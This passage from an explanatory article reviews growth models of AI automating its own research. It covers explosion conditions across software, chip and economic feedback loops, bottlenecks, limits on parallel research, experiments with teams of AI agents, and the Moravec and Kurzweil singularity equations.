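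The experiment would have to continue through several doublings, because r could start above 1 and then fall. It would also have to measure the efficiency of both training and running AI, since the compute needed to run each AI researcher determines how many can work at once on the same chips. A small experiment could mislead if its discoveries didn't work on the largest models. Only the leading companies have enough chips for a full-size one, and they don't have to publish the result. CSET notes that outsiders learn about the automation of AI research almost entirely from the companies' patchy, voluntary releases.

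## The 2026 model that reaches a singularity within six years

An explosion driven by software alone requires r above 1, and estimates range from below 1 to above it. But AI could also help design better chips, and the extra output it produces could pay for more of them. Davidson and colleagues combine these feedback loops in their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In their simulation, AI that does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

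### How the loops fit together

The model has three research sectors, for AI software, chips and all other technology, and a fourth sector that produces goods and services. AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software, and it can do some of the tasks in each sector. Better software therefore speeds up both chip design and software research, and so do better chips. A modest version of this loop already exists. Google has reportedly used AlphaChip, an AI method for laying out chips, in every generation of its AI chips since 2020 (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, working paper, January 2026 draft).

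The other kind of loop is economic, since higher output pays for more chips and research. The January draft explains that this matters for AI because spending on models can't keep growing at its current pace unless AI also makes the economy bigger. The cost of building a leading model has grown about tenfold every two years, and at that pace a single model would cost more than 1 percent of American GDP in 2028.

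The draft's condition for an explosion is

f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A / α + f_Y > 1

The letters S, H, A and Y stand for software, chips (hardware), other technology and production. Each f is the share of a sector's human tasks that AI takes over, each r is the returns to research in that sector, and α is labour's share of income, about 0.6. Every term measures the strength of one feedback loop. If AI takes over half the tasks in a sector where r is 1, that sector contributes 0.5. The term for other technology is also divided by α because better technology raises output, which funds more machines, and those machines raise output again. Growth explodes if the contributions add up to more than 1, even if each one is below 1.

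### Two sectors that explode only together

Suppose that AI does all the research on software and chips, that λ is 1 and β is 1.5 in both fields, and that the number of chips is fixed. Then r is 2/3 in each field, too low for either to explode alone.

If only software improves, each doubling of its efficiency doubles AI labour but makes the next improvement 2.83 (2^1.5) times harder. The growth rate falls by 29 percent, so the next doubling takes 41 percent longer. The same is true if only chips improve. But if software and chip efficiency both double, AI labour quadruples, while the difficulty in each field still rises 2.83-fold. The growth rate rises by 41 percent, so the next doubling takes 29 percent less time.

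| Doublings | Years if one field improves alone | Years if both improve together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 74.8 | 3.3 |
| No limit | never | 3.4 |

The result depends on how strongly each field helps the other. If doubling chip quality raised AI labour by only 41 percent, the contribution from chips would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. The total would then be exactly 1, and growth would be exponential. If the link were any weaker, progress would slow down.

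In this example, as in the January draft's calibration, the fields help each other only by adding to AI labour. Ideas can also pass directly from one field to another, as when a better chip lets people test algorithms they could not run before. Such spillovers would make an explosion easier.

### The calibration

Davidson and colleagues base their values for the returns to research on historical data. The values for chips and for other technology come from Bloom and colleagues, and the range for software comes from Epoch AI's estimates for chess programs and computer vision.

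| Sector | Returns to research (r) | Weight in the condition | Contribution of 5 percent automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 0.83 to 1.3 | about 1 | 0.05 |
| Chips | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Other technology | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Production | – | 1 | 0.05 |

The weights add up to about 7.5, so growth explodes once AI does a little over 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. Chips account for most of that total. If AI worked only on chip research, it would have to do 20 percent of the tasks there for growth to explode, whereas if it worked only on software, it would have to do essentially all of them.

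Growth responds slowly to automation at first. Automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector only doubles the long-run growth rate, even though the threshold is 13 percent. If a tenth of output depends on something that cannot grow, such as land, the threshold rises only to 14 percent.

In the headline case, software contributes 1 and the other sectors together contribute 0.33, for a total of 1.33. The model therefore does not require software returns above 1. With everything else unchanged, r for software could be as low as about 0.7, but not as low as the 0.4 to 0.6 that Ho and Whitfill get for a fixed stock of chips. Their correction only partly applies here, because the stock of chips grows.

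With less automation of software research, AI has to do more elsewhere. These thresholds follow from the same weights.

| Share of software research that AI does | Share it must do in every other sector |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | any share above 0 |
| 75% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 25% | 11.5% |
| 0% | 15.3% |

The headline case also depends on the model's assumption that doubling either software or chip quality doubles AI labour. If doubling either one raised AI labour by less than about 67 percent, growth would not explode with only 5 percent automation outside software.

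None of these calculations gives a date, because the condition depends only on the ratio of λ to β. The six-year figure comes from a separate simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call it an "illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration" in a later column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, and warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to explode.

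*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of conference slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), already used the condition that gives the 13 percent threshold. Neither the slides nor the January draft gave a date for the singularity or included bottlenecks. The NBER version added the six-year simulation and an analysis of bottlenecks.

### Forethought's odds for each loop

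The rule of adding up the loops was in use before the paper came out. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) took it from a talk Houlden gave on the model in December 2024 and used it in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough note for Forethought. They estimated the chance that each loop would produce accelerating progress by itself once AI had automated all the work of improving AI. Their estimates were about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, in which robots build the factories. They put the chance at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and about 90 percent for all three loops.

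These odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They also assume that the loops tend to succeed or fail together. If the software and chip-technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 82.5 percent, which is already above 75 percent. The note links the loops because extra intelligence may not help research much, which would weaken every loop.

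The note also treats chips in more detail than the working paper's calibration does. It starts from the same r of 5, but adjusts it because that figure counts all the inputs to chip research, including equipment. If thinking accounts for 60 percent of those inputs, r falls to 3. The note then doubles r to 6, because better chips can also train more capable AI, and lowers it to 4, because the easiest improvements will be gone. With an r of 3 in the working paper's condition, the general threshold would be 18 percent instead of 13.

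### What bottlenecks do to the result

The condition assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks. Under that assumption, enough AI labour on a few tasks can make up for a shortage of people on all the others. Without it, the threshold may be much more demanding.

If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI does 5 percent of the tasks in chip research, even unlimited AI labour would raise effective research labour by at most 11 percent, with all the people moved to the remaining 95 percent of tasks. This one-time gain can't sustain a feedback loop. The same limit applies to production and to the rest of technology. With bottlenecks like this, a singularity requires AI's share of tasks to keep rising.

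The NBER version accepts the problem and concludes that bottlenecks do not overturn the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". The reasoning is that each newly automated task frees people to work on the ones that are left. How fast is fast enough depends on the elasticity. For software research, a simple calculation gives the minimum. Let h be the share of tasks that people still do. When AI labour is abundant, effective research labour is proportional to

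h^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. To keep progress from slowing, this quantity has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. Each doubling of software efficiency must therefore reduce h by at least a factor of

2^((1−σ)/r)

If r is 1, that is a 29 percent cut in the remaining human tasks per doubling when σ is 0.5, and a 38 percent cut when σ is 0.3. An explosion requires a larger cut. The other loops can supply the AI labour that the formula assumes, but they don't reduce the number of tasks that only people can do.

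Training efficiency has roughly tripled every year since 2012. At that pace, the human share of software research would have to fall by 42 percent a year if σ is 0.5, or by 54 percent if σ is 0.3. In the first case, people would be doing about 6 percent of the research tasks they do now after five years. Automation would have to happen even faster if software progress sped up.

This is extremely fast by historical standards. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the human share of tasks in American business has fallen by about 1.7 percent a year since 1950. Such rapid automation may be happening inside AI companies, however. Anthropic's figures for its own research and development correspond to a fall of about 50 percent a year. But they count work that AI completed under high-level supervision, and that supervision may be one of the last tasks to be automated. Bigger training runs also caused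 part of the fall.

The pace therefore seems plausible for a few years in software research, but much less so in chip factories and the rest of the economy. Most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and much factory work is physical. If software research is the only area automated quickly enough, the model loses the feedback loops that were supposed to make up for weak software returns. Davidson and colleagues say in their column that bottlenecks are an important feature of the economics of AI, and describe their result as "a statement about possibility".

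### What the model takes as given

In the headline case, Davidson and colleagues choose the shares of tasks that are automated, and the model does not predict when AI will reach those shares. The six years begin only once AI does all software research.

The January draft's equations assume that a fixed share of output goes to chips and adds to the stock of computing power at once. In reality, a company may have to wait years for a factory and a power supply. The 2025 slides list construction time among the model's omissions, along with the extra cost of expanding quickly. Construction time matters more for a six-year forecast than for the explosion condition, because a delay of two or three years in each round of investment would use up much of the six years.

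The values of r are estimated from long periods of human research. The January draft assumes that they would be the same for AI, though it mentions that they could be higher because copies of an AI, unlike new recruits, would not get worse as their number grew. The estimates for software also assume roughly steady growth, but AI research has been booming. The r of 0.32 for other technology is an estimate for the whole economy, so it already includes some of the progress in software and chips.

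The model also lets any number of researchers work at once, which Trammell considers implausible, and lets each improvement take effect immediately.

### Criticism and replies

Paul Luk, an economist at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, discussed the 2025 version at the conference where Davidson and colleagues presented it. In *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"* (Luk 2025), he objected that research effort is hard to measure and that r might not be stable. The low threshold depends mainly on the r of 5 for chips, which comes from Moore's law. With an r of 2 instead, the threshold rises from 13 to about 22 percent.

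This is a good criticism of the 13 percent figure, but it barely weakens the headline case. With AI doing all software research, the total falls only from 1.33 to 1.18. Even if chips stopped improving, it would be 1.08, provided that r for software is 1. If r for software were instead 0.83, the lower estimate, the total would be 0.91 and growth would not explode. Good returns to chip research can therefore keep the total above 1 when returns to software research are weak.

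In their slides, Davidson and colleagues reported no sign that the returns behind Moore's law had been falling. They are less confident in the January draft, because the most advanced chips already have features described as 2 nanometres, which may be close to the physical limit. They respond by treating their condition as a threshold for a temporary take-off, which requires returns to stay roughly constant only for a while. This reasonably answers the objection that output can't be infinite, but a forecast of explosive growth still depends on the returns lasting for the whole six years.

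Luk also asked how the result fits with much lower forecasts, such as Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by a total of 0.7 percent over ten years. New technology often spreads slowly, and if people want company and care from other people, Baumol's cost disease could hold growth back. The bottleneck analysis in the NBER version partly addresses the Baumol objection by showing what would have to happen for growth to explode anyway, but it does not show that people would accept AI in jobs that provide company and care. The result differs from Acemoglu's estimate largely because the model starts with far more automation and lets AI speed up research.

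Davidson and colleagues end the 2025 slides by raising the objection that automating agriculture did not cause an explosion, even though tractors produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people could invent better tractors. They suggest that perhaps it did put the economy on track for one, that diminishing returns are weaker in software and chips, or that some limit outside the model prevented one. The demographic transition is probably a better explanation, since richer families were already having fewer children by the time tractors were common.

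*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper co-written by Halperin, builds on the network model but raises doubts about the links between sectors. In the network model, better software is equally useful for every task that AI does. The newer paper distinguishes narrow abilities, such as optimising AI training, from the broad abilities that most work requires. An AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at running a chip factory. If the gains turned out to be narrow, software research could accelerate while the other loops remained weak.

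Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They estimate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point gain on the index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on how much faster engineers say they work with AI, the actual gain has averaged around 9 percent per point since the first coding agents came out, though the researchers see ample evidence that it has been rising lately. Their definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds computing power and the number of researchers fixed, so the shortfall does not rule out an explosion that also relies on better chips and higher output.

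## Whether unlimited researchers can work at once

The idea production function puts no upper limit on what extra researchers can achieve. With λ at 0.6, for example, about 74 million times as many researchers would make a year's progress in ten minutes.

Trammell objected to this in July 2026, in a paper and an accompanying report for Epoch AI. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots, which would not become twice as productive in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers joined its staff. Somebody has to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

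Models of AI research quickly reach a point where many researchers share each paper. In Forethought's toy model, one AI researcher takes a month to write a paper. In the version where growth explodes, about a million researchers work on the twenty-first doubling, which needs about 6,650 papers. Roughly 158 researchers therefore share each paper and finish it in under five hours.

In ordinary production, a second robot factory is as useful as the first, but a second copy of a blueprint adds almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

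### The scarcer of two inputs

Trammell therefore adds a second input to research, which he calls parallelization technology. It consists of the tools and organisation that let many researchers do useful, non-duplicated work at once, such as the software Anthropic has built for running teams of AI agents. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the technology for using it. In the notation of the idea production function, this becomes

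dA/dt = δ [min(L, P)]^λ A^(1−β)

where P is the largest amount of effort that present tools can put to use at one time. If P is 1,000 and a laboratory has 500 researchers, another 500 will help. If it already has 1,000, another million will add nothing.

P can rise as technology improves, and the outcome depends on how fast. On a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce L. Suppose that it also multiplies P by 2^φ (phi). Once the workforce has outgrown P, the exponent becomes

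ε = φλ − β

so growth accelerates only if φ is above 1/r. The formula for imperfect copies of Ava had the same form, but there the discount applied from the start.

The table covers Trammell's three cases and adds a fourth in which P rises even more slowly. In all four, λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2. Software starts at 1 and initially grows at 100 percent a year, with the workforce already at the limit.

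| Outcome | φ | Rise in P with each doubling of software | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard result survives | 1 | 100% | 4 | infinite | – | – |
| Slower explosion | 0.75 | 68% | 3.2 | 16 | 256 | infinite |
| Exponential growth | 0.5 | 41% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 |
| Slowing growth | 0.25 | 19% | 2.4 | 5.1 | 9.4 | 16 |

In the first case, P keeps up with the workforce, so the limit never matters. In the second, P falls behind the workforce but still rises faster than needed to offset the growing difficulty of research. In the third, P rises just fast enough to offset that difficulty, so automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

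Laboratories might well start with a workforce below the limit P, which changes the results a lot. If P is initially ten times the workforce, software in the second case improves 10,000-fold before the limit matters, and the singularity comes after 2.02 years instead of 2. In the third case, the limit starts to matter after a 100-fold improvement, and growth then continues at ten times its initial rate. Most people would probably call that an explosion, though it isn't a singularity. Trammell thinks that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but he objects that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, especially as a guide to its date.

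### Waiting and coordinating

No matter how many chips a company had, it could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell shows this with a model of 10 trillion parameters, each of which can only be 0 or 1. There are 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and just storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

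A more realistic company has to choose its experiments, and many choices depend on earlier results. Training a model is itself a long chain of calculations, each starting from the result of the last. More chips let the company run more chains at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each chain finish sooner.

A laboratory can avoid some of the waiting by running the next experiments before the result is in. If today's experiment has ten possible outcomes, the laboratory can run all ten versions of tomorrow's experiment today. Parallel work can replace sequential work in this way, but each day skipped multiplies the number of experiments by ten, so skipping three days takes about a thousand experiments and skipping six takes about a million.

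Trammell also attributes the limit to coordination. A million AI researchers have to divide the promising directions among themselves without overlapping, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Suppose there are 1,000 equally promising directions and each agent picks one at random. A hundred agents will cover about 95 of them, a thousand will cover about 632, and ten thousand will cover nearly all. With perfect coordination, a thousand agents would cover every direction, and any additional agents would have nothing new to explore.

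*AReaL-RSI* (2026), which describes a system for running teams of AI researchers, warns that agents can duplicate work, and that sharing results indiscriminately can make them all settle on one approach too early. In its tests on programs for AI chips, agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote programs that took 2 to 28 percent less time to run than those written by agents working independently. They also did better than agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles. This is a small example of better parallelization technology.

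Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a defined request and answer, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. A large research organisation probably needs both kinds of collaboration.

### Why past growth is a poor guide

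If researchers were always scarcer than the means of using them, min(L, P) was always equal to L. The data used to estimate r would then be the same whether P was twice the workforce or a million times as large, so the size of P can't be inferred from them.

Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually kept ahead of growth in research effort. That is plausible when effort grows by a few percent a year, which leaves decades to improve laboratories, journals and management. It is a much less safe assumption if AI takes over research and the workforce grows several hundredfold.

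The old estimates can still rule out an explosion on fixed hardware. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, r is below 1, and there is no explosion with or without a limit on parallel work. If r is above 1, the question remains open until someone also measures how fast P can rise. Cunningham and colleagues, including Trammell, likewise note that dividing one growth rate by the other gives the returns to research only while growth is steady, and they do not expect growth to stay steady if self-improvement takes off.

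Patent counts from cities are little help in predicting what happens when a laboratory's workforce doubles in a week. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of AI agents, notes that patents rise with a city's population to the power of about 1.15, so a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as many. This might seem to be evidence against any limit on how many researchers can work at once, but inventive people also move to large cities, and cities take generations to grow.

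*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. On average, each doubling of tokens went with about 7 percent more experiments. This could be an early sign of the limit, but a shortage of chips for experiments would have the same effect, and some of the tokens may have gone into making each experiment better.

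### What could raise the limit

Trammell writes that new copies of an AI researcher would start with the same knowledge, need no years of training, and be able to read each other's code and experiment logs. He expects this to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. Such a jump raises P without changing φ, so the limit still applies but starts to matter later.

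Each AI could also improve as a researcher much faster than people can. Better judgement about which experiments to run would speed up progress without adding researchers. AI systems presumably won't leave to found rival companies, and in some growth models keeping researchers together helps technological progress a great deal.

Copies of one AI model tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. This was also the objection to a company staffed entirely by Avas. But developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain, so they might eventually build teams more varied than any group of people. If methods for creating variety kept improving along with AI, they would raise φ as well as P.

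Cunningham and colleagues instead accept that the strength of the feedback will change. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration applies to one moment and doesn't assume that λ and β stay constant. If a loop accelerates for a while and then reaches a limit, the result is what they call a "growth spurt", and they think even that would be notable. This is a reasonable position for anyone worried about the next few years, though it means giving up the claim of a finite-time singularity.

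The objection is also weaker against an explosion in output. A fully automated economy can copy its factories as well as its laboratories, so even if limits on parallel research prevented output from becoming infinite at a finite date, economic growth could still accelerate, as it does in the Y = AK model with steady technical progress.

Naam, a futurist, is more pessimistic than Trammell. He argues that extra agents mostly solve problems faster and do much less to solve harder ones. In his comparison, the measured gains from larger teams are far below those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion. The distinction between speed and difficulty is useful, but those models depend on speed, so it weakens them only if AI research requires breakthroughs that no number of today's agents could make. Naam also extrapolates the measured curves to a billion agents, far beyond the size of any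 team in the experiments.

### Experiments with growing teams

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. One candidate is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The experiment should show where extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating it with better coordination tools could show how far that point moves. Every group must start from the same point. Otherwise, it would be hard to separate the limit on parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem.

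Trammell's paper also suggests a test based on the history of NanoGPT. If ten past improvements each work without the others, ten teams could have found them in the same week. If each one helps only once the previous one is in place, more teams would not have saved much time.

Several research groups have run parts of the main experiment. The largest comparison is in *Agensh* (2026), where teams of agents tried to rebuild existing software within six hours. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, 128 agents reached 51 percent and 1,024 reached 55 percent. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that. Because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, the returns may be falling more slowly than they appear to be.

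The time taken to reach a given score is closer to the quantity used in the growth models. Eight agents passed 30 percent of the tests by the 90-minute check, and 128 agents did so by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were roughly three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. This figure is rough because the checks were far apart. Rebuilding a known program is also easier to divide up than research is.

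The benefit of adding agents depends on what they do. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), two agents assigned to planning improved on a single agent's result by 3.2 percent, and sixteen improved on it by 7.1 percent. The planners kept learning new things about the program they had to reproduce, while additional agents for writing or checking code only divided work that the lead agent could already manage.

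*AutoScientists* (2026) comes closest to Trammell's proposal, because its agents ran scientific experiments and one task was to improve the training of a small GPT model. The best team size differed across its three tasks, and the largest team was never the best. On one task, the two smallest teams beat the standard team of nine. On the GPT task, the final error varied by less than half a percent between team sizes. In a separate test, the same team used one, two or four chips. Its speed rose less than in proportion to the number of chips, because the agents needed a fixed amount of time to think about each experiment.

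These teams were tiny compared with the ones that worked on mathematics in autumn 2026. About 10,000 agents worked at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI, according to *Avalon-M1*. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of Anthropic's agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and that a team of 1,000 later reproduced it. The September run took 11 days, and the later one took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

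That is almost nine times as fast, but the two teams used different models and tools, so the gain can't be attributed to team size. The Navier–Stokes result also doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have needed ten times as long or hardly any longer. Mathematics is also unusually easy to divide among agents, because a long proof breaks into many smaller statements, a computer can check each one, and nobody has to wait for a training run. The best controlled test of large teams may be in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, which *Avalon-M1* cites. It compared teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and found that scores rose with diminishing returns as teams grew.

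These results concern the returns to a larger team with a particular set of tools. The three cases depend on φ, which describes how much the useful size of a team grows as AI improves. Measuring φ would require repeating the experiment with several generations of AI and letting each build its own coordination tools, which nobody seems to have done yet.

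## Whether each round of improvement can become instant

Each round of improvement takes time, because somebody has to find a change that helps, build or train the new system and put it to work. The basic equation sets this time to zero. If every round must take some minimum time, however short, a feedback loop can't reach infinity at a finite date.

### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

In the earliest of these models, each round of improvement is shorter than the last. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out milestones for AI, with human-level machines arriving between 2022 and 2076. As Ord retells the argument, AI would at some point do the work behind Moore's law, so each doubling of computing speed would halve the time to the next. Chalmers later borrowed this as the "speed explosion", in which doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and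 the whole series ends after 4 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec turned the idea into differential equations. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers:

V = e^W and dW/dt = 1 + V

Each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. In the growth rate of knowledge, the 1 represents people working at a steady pace, and V represents the computers' contribution. While V is small, knowledge grows steadily and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once V is large, knowledge and speed both go to infinity at a finite date.

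Moravec admitted that V = e^W, in which speed (V) rises exponentially with knowledge (W), was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. But a singularity still occurs if speed rises only as the square of knowledge. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above 1 is enough. With an exponent of 1 + 1/n and suitable units, the singularity comes at time n, so an exponent closer to 1 only delays it.

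The programmer Hal Finney, who had presented similar equations, thought they left out too much. The mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec* quotes his argument that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and "friction" from coordinating ever more computers and people. The person replying complained more harshly that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. Later modellers started from the economists' equation, in which β stands for Finney's diminishing returns and λ for the friction.

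Kurzweil objected to the infinity itself. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord cites, Kurzweil found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world", and preferred the equation

dA/dt = k A log A

Growth under this equation is faster than exponential, and Kurzweil thought such growth was already visible in the long-run data on computing.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

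For Kurzweil's equation, the integral in Ord's blow-up condition is

t* = ∫ dA / (k A log A)

Substituting u = log A turns this into the integral of 1/(k u), which is (log u)/k. This grows extremely slowly but without limit, so A cannot reach infinity in finite time.

Here log A grows exponentially, so squaring A always takes the same amount of time. Suppose that A starts at 10 and squares every year. It is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it has 1,025 digits, but it is still finite. This is a Type I explosion, which the basic equation can't produce.

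Slightly stronger feedback brings the singularity back. If the equation contains (log A)^(1+ε) instead of log A, with ε above zero, then log A follows the basic equation. Each squaring of A takes less time than the last by a fixed percentage, so infinitely many squarings fit into a finite time. Moravec had found the same result by squaring the logarithm.

Ord thinks an equation like Kurzweil's could describe AI research if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with log A, because researchers learn a little from one another. But if ideas also get harder to find in proportion to any power of A, however small, that power eventually outgrows the logarithm and growth becomes slower than exponential.

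The equation also doesn't resolve Kurzweil's own objection. In the example, A passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in the seventh year. A finite world rules out that much growth just as it rules out infinite growth. The equation is more useful as a counterexample to the claim that an ever-rising growth rate implies a singularity.

### Growth in rounds

The equations so far treat improvement as a continuous flow. Ord points out that feedback usually comes in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in jumps. That delay is too short to matter, but a round of AI improvement can take months or years.

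If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, with time in years, A becomes infinite after one year. If A instead gains A² all at once at the end of each year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. Growth keeps accelerating, but A is always finite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each one adds a finite amount.

The generation time, the time that one round takes, is a year throughout this example. Yet the doubling time approaches zero, falling from about 130 days in the third year to 67 in the fourth and 34 in the fifth. Ord therefore warns against using doubling times to decide whether growth will reach infinity.

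Ord then lets the length of the rounds vary and proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the total time is infinite. Then only finitely many rounds are complete by any given date. Each has added a finite amount, so A is finite on that date.
2. Suppose the total gain is finite. Then A can never exceed its starting level plus that total, no matter how many rounds there are.
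3. Suppose the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite. Then every round finishes before a certain date. For any level one chooses, some round takes A past it, and that round also finishes before the date. So A passes every finite level in time.

The gains in the third case don't need to grow. Adding 1 in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on, because that series also adds up to infinity.

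Ord illustrates this with two extreme examples. In one, the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after four rounds, or 25 months, it has 620 digits. But there is no singularity, because the round times add up to infinity and so only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Reaching the hundredth year takes about 10^43 rounds.

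In the other, the rounds shrink slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. The rounds now take about 101 years in total, and A is infinite at the end. Yet one year before the end, A has risen by only about 461, and one second before the end, by less than 2,200.

So the process without a singularity would transform the world in about two years, while the one with a singularity would hardly be noticeable for a century. We can use the theorem to determine whether a model reaches infinity, but not whether its growth is dramatic.

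Solomonoff's doublings meet both conditions. According to Ord, Moravec also worked out how much faster each generation of machines must be for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If it is n times as fast, the total time grows without limit, although the first million rounds take only about 29 years.

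Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Developing a new way of printing chips can take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes it a good researcher. If the model itself stayed the same, the gains from rewriting its tools would probably run out quickly.

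### What a fixed delay does

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In the software equation, a better AI adds to the research workforce as soon as it exists. Li and colleagues assume instead that deploying an improvement takes a fixed time D, so that today's workforce depends on the software of D months ago. In the notation of the software model, this becomes

dA/dt = δ A(t)^(1−β) [C A(t − D)]^λ

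If D is above zero, A stays finite at every date, whatever the value of r. If D is three months, for example, the workforce during the first three months depends only on software that existed before the start. That workforce is finite, so it makes finite progress. The software from those three months then determines the workforce for the next three months, which also makes finite progress, and so on.

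Growth can still be extremely fast. When r is above 1, log A eventually grows by a factor of r every D months. If the delay is three months and r is 1.386, the value implied by Chan and colleagues' estimates, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

The delay also has a large effect early on. Without it, Li and colleagues' smooth version of the equation becomes infinite after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, and with A constant until the loop starts, A rises only elevenfold in that time. After two years it has risen about 50-fold, not much more than the 40-fold rise from steady doubling every 4.5 months. But after three years it has risen nearly 5,000-fold, compared with 256-fold for steady doubling.

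A shorter delay also removes the singularity but would matter much less in practice. With a delay of one day, log A would eventually double about every two days, and for most of the 17 months A would stay close to the path that leads to infinity. How much the delay matters therefore depends on its length and on whether AI can keep shortening it.

Li and colleagues' proof also covers only one kind of delay. It doesn't apply if some improvements take effect at once while others have to wait. The instant improvements could then make a singularity possible again, but only if they could keep producing more instant improvements without help from the delayed ones.

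### Retraining from scratch

Training is the most obvious source of delay in AI research. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months, and a company might release such models one to two years apart. Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examines whether this delay would block an intelligence explosion.

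Davidson answered that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. A laboratory that makes training twice as efficient can use the gain to train a smarter model or to train an equally good one in half the time. It can therefore keep shortening its training runs by giving up some of the gains in capability.

Davidson's central estimate is that software must double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the laboratory must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 percent longer. In the basic equation, ε falls from 0.2 to 0.17, which still leads to a singularity.

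Retraining matters more when the feedback is strong. If one doubling of software were enough to double the speed of progress, retraining would raise the number needed to two. With the ε of 0.39 from Chan and colleagues' estimates, retraining would raise the number from 2.6 to 3.6, or by about 40 percent.

This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models in which the first fully automated AI researcher arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long, and software progress starts about ten times faster than in 2025. In the versions with retraining, half the computing power goes into research and half into training. The table shows how many months pass before AI capability becomes infinite in these models.

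| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
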